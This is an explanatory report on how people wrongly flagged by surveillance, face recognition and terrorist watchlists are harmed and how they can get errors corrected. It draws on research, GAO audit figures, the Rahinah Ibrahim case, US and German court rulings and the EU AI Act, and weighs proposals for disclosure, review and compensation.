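People may change their behaviour because they fear being wrongly flagged, even if they never are. Researchers have found signs of this, although most studied surveillance in general rather than the effect of wrong flags.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. Views fell by about a fifth, and the long-term trend changed from rising to falling. This is good evidence that something changed at the time of the leaks, but page counts don't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news.

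*Mapping Muslims* (2013), by a legal clinic at the City University of New York and two advocacy groups, draws on 57 interviews about speech and worship with Muslims in New York. The police had sent informants into mosques and student groups there. Some people said they had stopped attending a mosque, changed how they dressed or avoided talking about politics. The interviews can explain people's reasons, but they can't show how common these reactions were, because the interviewers did not choose people at random and the organisations behind the report opposed the police programme.

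Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq (2010) asked 300 Muslim New Yorkers by telephone whether they would cooperate with the police against terrorism (*Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*). Those who thought the police treated people fairly were more willing to help. This matters for screening because the police often learn about attackers from people who know them, and people who feel wrongly suspected may stop reporting them. But the survey questioned people only once, so it can't prove that unfair treatment makes them less willing to help. People who already distrust the police may be more likely to judge police conduct unfair.

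Sarah Brayne's *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014) uses two large national surveys of young Americans. People whom the police had stopped, arrested or jailed were less likely than others to use hospitals and banks or hold formal jobs, all of which create records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or volunteer groups, which mostly don't keep them. This suggests that they were avoiding records rather than withdrawing from public life in general. Brayne adjusted for many differences between the groups, but an observational study can't rule out the effects of differences that the surveys didn't measure. Most of these people had come into contact with the police for reasons unrelated to screening.

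If Brayne is right, wrongful flags could also make screening less accurate, because people who avoid banks and employers would have less complete records.

### Cases that nobody counts

No list of wrongful arrests involving face recognition is complete. The ACLU's complaint counts 15 in the United States, while *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (Minor, 2026) counts more than two dozen. Jacksonville's prosecutors told Action News Jax they had identified two cases involving the local sheriff's office, Dillon's and Richardson's. Journalists reported Nick's case a few months later.

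Some cases take years to become public. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis in August 2021 became public in January 2025, and Kimberlee Williams's arrest for Maryland police in June 2021 became public in April 2026. So a low number of known cases from the last two or three years does not necessarily mean that police are making fewer mistakes.

Courts don't settle every disputed match either. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives used a face search to identify Willie Allen Lynch as the seller in a $50 drug deal, although the algorithm had assigned the match low confidence. Lynch maintained that the match was false but, according to the complaint, could not get enough information before trial to challenge the system. His case can't safely be counted as either a proven error or a correct match.

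The known cases probably also differ from the unknown ones. Dillon had the ACLU's help, and Richardson had his employer's timesheets. Someone who was home alone on the night of the crime would find it much harder to prove the software wrong, and some innocent people may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. According to Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants police to stop using the technology, most people on the ACLU's list are people of colour, and the largest group is Black. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office rejects any assumption that the software discriminates by skin tone. Fifteen cases that reached the press can't settle that dispute, although laboratory tests of some face recognition software have found more false matches for Black people.

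Milder harms leave even less evidence. A traveller questioned for an hour has little reason to sue, and a person under covert surveillance can't sue. Lawsuits and newspapers therefore over-represent arrests. Most errors lead instead to delays, refusals or secret checks, which appear only in the agencies' own records, if they keep any. An agency could count these harms by recording, for every flag, what its staff did to the person, how long it lasted and whether the suspicion proved correct.

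## How a wrongly flagged person gets the error corrected

To get an error corrected, a flagged person must learn about the flag, see the reasons for it and dispute them. The agency must then correct the original entry and every copy in other systems. If any of these five steps fails, the error can persist. Auditors and federal judges have closely examined the American procedure for the terrorist watchlist, so it is a useful example of how this happens.

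### Learning of the flag and complaining

The US government generally neither confirms nor denies that a person is on the watchlist, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, the public version of its 2025 audit. The FBI instructs police not to tell drivers they stop about a listing. A person who gets searched before every flight may suspect they are listed, but an old customs violation or chance could also explain the searches.

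Travellers can complain to DHS's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP). Staff check the complainant against the watchlist and send any exact or near match to the FBI center that maintains it. A unit there decides whether the complainant is the listed person and, if so, whether the listing should stand. The complainant eventually gets a letter, which usually doesn't disclose whether he or she was ever on the list.

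US citizens and permanent residents sent TRIP about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO traced what happened to the 289 that were related to the watchlist.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Not on the list, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 |
| On the list, no change | 171 |
| On the list, removed | 88 |
| On the list, moved to a less restrictive part | 9 |

The last three rows probably describe the same 268 Americans as the oversight board's figures. Those 268 people were fewer than one in 20 of the Americans on the list.

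TRIP handles only travel problems. Just Security points out that it offers nothing to listed people who suffer in other ways, such as a frozen bank account. Members of Congress and the agencies' own complaints offices refer people back to TRIP. Freedom of information requests usually produce another refusal to confirm or deny, and inspectors general can investigate but can't change an entry. If someone who has complained to TRIP also sues, the center gives the agencies involved ten days to update their information, and it may then remove the person before a judge rules.

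### Seeing the reasons and disputing them

The No Fly List is the part of the watchlist that bars people from flights. Normally, only US citizens and permanent residents who were refused boarding because they are on it can learn that they are listed. They can ask the government to confirm this and, where it thinks this possible, to give the reasons. They can then submit evidence and finally appeal to the head of the TSA.

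Nine people asked for this information in the period GAO studied. The government removed one of them from the No Fly List, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person took an appeal to the final stage and stayed on the list. These cases are too few to show whether the procedure is fair, but they do show that few people use the only route that provides reasons.

Federal law requires the redress process to be "timely and fair". The agencies apparently had no overall time limits for answering watchlist complaints, so GAO urged them to agree on some and to monitor the limits that individual agencies had set. It also wanted the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified evidence behind many entries, to review its listings of Americans every year and write down its redress procedures. GAO made 24 recommendations in all. None of the agencies that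 responded disagreed, but by August 2025 the agencies had carried out one.

The oversight board recommended that the government also tell Americans that they are on the Selectee List, which triggers extra searches at airports, if officers have searched them repeatedly and they complain. The board was the main advocate for its proposals, but by April 2026 it had a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

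### Why a mistaken identity is easier to correct

A traveller who shares a name with a listed person can prove the mistake with a passport. The listed person stays on the watchlist, so the agency doesn't have to reveal any intelligence or admit that it suspected the wrong person. US Customs and Border Protection creates an override record so that its officers won't stop the traveller again. The TSA adds the traveller to a "Cleared List" and issues a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights.

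The number works only if the traveller enters it correctly, and the Cleared List doesn't help during a traffic stop. The traveller also has to give more personal data. A Sainsbury's customer had to do the same to learn that he was not in a shop's face database.

Someone whom the government has identified correctly but suspects wrongly cannot correct the error by proving who they are. The evidence is in the agency's files, and the person has to disprove an accusation without knowing what it is. An official who grants a request for removal takes a risk, because removing a future attacker from the list would be a far more visible mistake than leaving a harmless person on it.

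The review may also add no new evidence. A federal court found that the center's redress unit did no fieldwork of its own and worked from existing records, which it might or might not ask the nominating agency to update.

### Rahinah Ibrahim's case

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form to put Rahinah Ibrahim, the Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on several watchlists. The form listed six, and he was supposed to tick the ones she should *not* be on. Kelley instead ticked the four he wanted her on, so she ended up on the other two, the No Fly List and a border inspection database. He learned of his mistake in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

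Kelley had meant to list Ibrahim, so correcting the form would not have cleared her. According to an appeals court opinion reprinted by the Justice Department (2019), nobody outside the government knows why the FBI first took an interest in her. The government conceded at trial that she had never been a threat to national security.

On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport in a wheelchair, recovering from surgery, with her 14-year-old daughter. The airline called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then told her they had taken her off the No Fly List, and she flew the next day. But she was still in the main watchlist database and on two lists that draw on it, the Selectee List and the State Department's visa list, according to an unredacted copy of the trial judgment from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California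 (2014).

The error then affected Ibrahim's visa. The day after the arrest, a State Department official wrote that a stack of pending visa revocations, including hers, contained "virtually no derogatory information". The official said there was no practical way to find out why the FBI was investigating these people, so the department would treat the existence of an investigation as sufficient grounds to revoke a visa. The department revoked hers on 31 January. A colleague explained that the idea was "to revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new one. Ibrahim found out in March, when she tried to fly back from Kuala Lumpur to see a thesis adviser who was very ill.

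She complained to the TSA that month. The agency replied almost a year later, after she had sued. It wrote that it had modified her records "where it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted", but did not disclose whether it had found anything to correct. In 2009 she applied for a visa to attend her lawsuit, and a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

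The government refused her another visa for the December 2013 trial, and her lawyers learned of this in the courtroom from the government's lawyers. One of her daughters, a US citizen who was due to testify, could not board her flight because of a separate government error, which officials corrected quickly. Judge William Alsup had to clear the public from the courtroom at least ten times to protect information the government considered sensitive.

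Alsup, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Ibrahim in January 2014. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014) explains why removing her name from one list was not enough. The main database copies entries to other agencies' systems, and deleting the original did not automatically delete the copies. Bad information could spread "like a bad credit report that will never go away". Alsup held that the TSA's letter fell short of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He ordered the agencies to search every watchlist, remove or annotate any information that came from the 2004 form, and have officials swear that they had done so. They also had to tell her whether she was on the No Fly List.

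The judgment did not get her a visa. The refusals rested on classified information, and courts generally can't review visa decisions. Alsup noted that some legal grounds for refusal don't require the applicant to be dangerous, such as being the spouse or child of someone whom the law excludes. When the appeals court ruled on her lawyers' fees in January 2019, the government had still not let her return.

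Few people could pursue such a case. Ibrahim's law firm worked without pay, hoping to recover its fees from the government if it won. Alsup cut the firm's fee claim by almost 90%. Five years after the trial judgment, an 11-judge appeals panel found that he had applied the wrong tests and sent it back for recalculation.

### What courts and laws require

Alsup's ruling was narrow because the government admitted the mistake. He thought the government could keep its watchlists secret until it took concrete action against a person, and could make secret exceptions to its own "reasonable suspicion" standard.

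Five months later, in *Latif v. Holder*, a federal judge in Oregon ruled for 13 citizens and permanent residents who could not fly. The judge held that the government had violated due process by neither confirming that they were on the No Fly List nor giving them reasons. The government responded in 2015 with the procedure that nine people used, according to GAO's figures. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court found that procedure adequate, although it lets the government withhold some of its reasons.

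Listed people who can still fly have weaker rights. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021) another appeals court held that delays and searches at airports and borders were not serious enough to require such a procedure. An American whom officers question for hours on every trip may therefore have no constitutional right to an explanation, unlike one whom they bar from a single flight. But the government cannot always end a lawsuit by taking the person off the list. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after the FBI removed him from the No Fly List, because the FBI's assurances did not rule out relisting him for the same conduct.

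In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on an earlier stage, the search itself. It found state laws in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional because they let police analyse large linked databases automatically without a sufficiently specific danger. Hesse was using software from the American company Palantir, and Hamburg had not yet started. The court reasoned that police need stronger grounds as they use more data and more complex methods. The ruling should reduce the number of harmless people whom police flag, but it doesn't give a flagged person a way to see or correct the result.

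Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It classes many other police and border uses of AI as "high-risk" and requires those systems to have logs, accuracy testing and human oversight. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. However, EU or national law can restrict that right, and the Act does not cover systems used only for national security or defence. A rule that an officer wrote by hand may not count as AI, in which case the Act does not cover it either.

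Under the Act as passed, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for police and border uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so someone flagged in December 2026 may not yet be able to rely on them. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### The case for secrecy

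Agencies argue that a real target who learns he is listed can change his behaviour to avoid detection, destroy evidence, and may work out who informed on him. Alsup accepted much of this and compared watchlists with investigations of organised crime, which would fail if the police announced them.

To keep its list secret, an agency also has to avoid telling people that they are not on it. If it told every unlisted complainant "you are not listed", anyone who got a vaguer answer would know they were on the list.

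The argument for keeping a listing secret is strongest when the person has noticed nothing, as with covert surveillance, and weakest when the agency has already acted openly. A man turned away by an airline knows that the government is interested in him, so confirming his listing tells him little. The government has confirmed No Fly listings to Americans since 2015. The board's proposal for the Selectee List applies the same reasoning to people whom officers have repeatedly searched.

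Telling people why they are listed is more sensitive than telling them that they are listed. If someone learns they were listed for meeting a particular man in March, that could identify an informer. But secrecy can also hide ordinary mistakes. Ibrahim's lawyers spent years fighting the government's claims of privilege, and Judge Alsup concluded that revealing the FBI's error had not exposed any useful source or method.

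### Testing the compromises

An agency can summarise its reasons without revealing the source. The TSA already does something like this for transport workers: when it denies a security credential, it may send a letter summarising the adverse information without confirming that the worker is on the watchlist. A summary helps only if it is specific enough to answer. Someone told that he "attended a meeting in Lahore in 2019" can show that he was in hospital at the time, but if told only that he "associates with extremists", he has to guess what to rebut. Alsup also suggested that agents interview the person about the points that worry them without revealing the details, though he was unsure whether even that would be safe in every case.

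The board asked the government to consider letting lawyers with security clearance see the classified evidence on a client's behalf. These lawyers could spot a mistaken date or a weak source. But a lawyer who can't discuss the evidence with the client can't ask for the innocent explanation, which often only the client knows. Britain has had the same problem with its "special advocates", who represent people in closed hearings, and its courts have in some cases required the government to disclose at least the gist of the evidence. A cleared lawyer is therefore most useful when the client also receives a summary of the evidence.

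If the police refuse to show someone a file about them, European data protection law lets that person ask an independent regulator to check it. The regulator can order a correction but may tell the person only that it has made the checks. This protects the agency's secrets but leaves the person unsure whether an error was found or corrected.

**Expiry dates.** An entry could lapse after a fixed time unless an official recorded a current reason to renew it. This is the only one of these proposals that helps people who don't know they are listed, and it reveals nothing to targets. Figures from a 2007 Justice Department audit, which Alsup cited, suggest how much it could achieve. A review of about six months cut the No Fly List from 71,872 records to 34,230. Of the 388 complaints that the center closed between January 2005 and February 2007, only 20%, about 78, led to a removal from the watchlist.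 The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some people removed from the No Fly List may have stayed on the wider watchlist.

About 28 people could review 6,000 entries for Americans on the list each year, spending a full day on each. Reviewing a million entries every two years would take about 150 people at half an hour each. Half an hour leaves little time to look for new evidence, and officials short of time might renew every entry.

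Letting entries expire could also remove a real target from the list. MI5 closed its file on the Manchester bomber almost three years before he attacked. An agency could reduce that risk by moving lapsed entries to an archive that analysts can search but that doesn't cause anyone to be stopped.

**Compensation.** Paying people who are wrongly flagged makes false positives cost the agency money. If all 10,000 people wrongly flagged in the 10-million example missed a flight and received $500, the agency would pay $5 million a year. If it paid everyone who missed a flight and was later allowed to fly, it wouldn't have to explain why it had stopped them, but some of the money would go to real targets. Payment doesn't correct a record, so the agency has to do that too. Ibrahim had settled her claims for damages by July 2009 but didn't get a court order to clean up the records until 2014.
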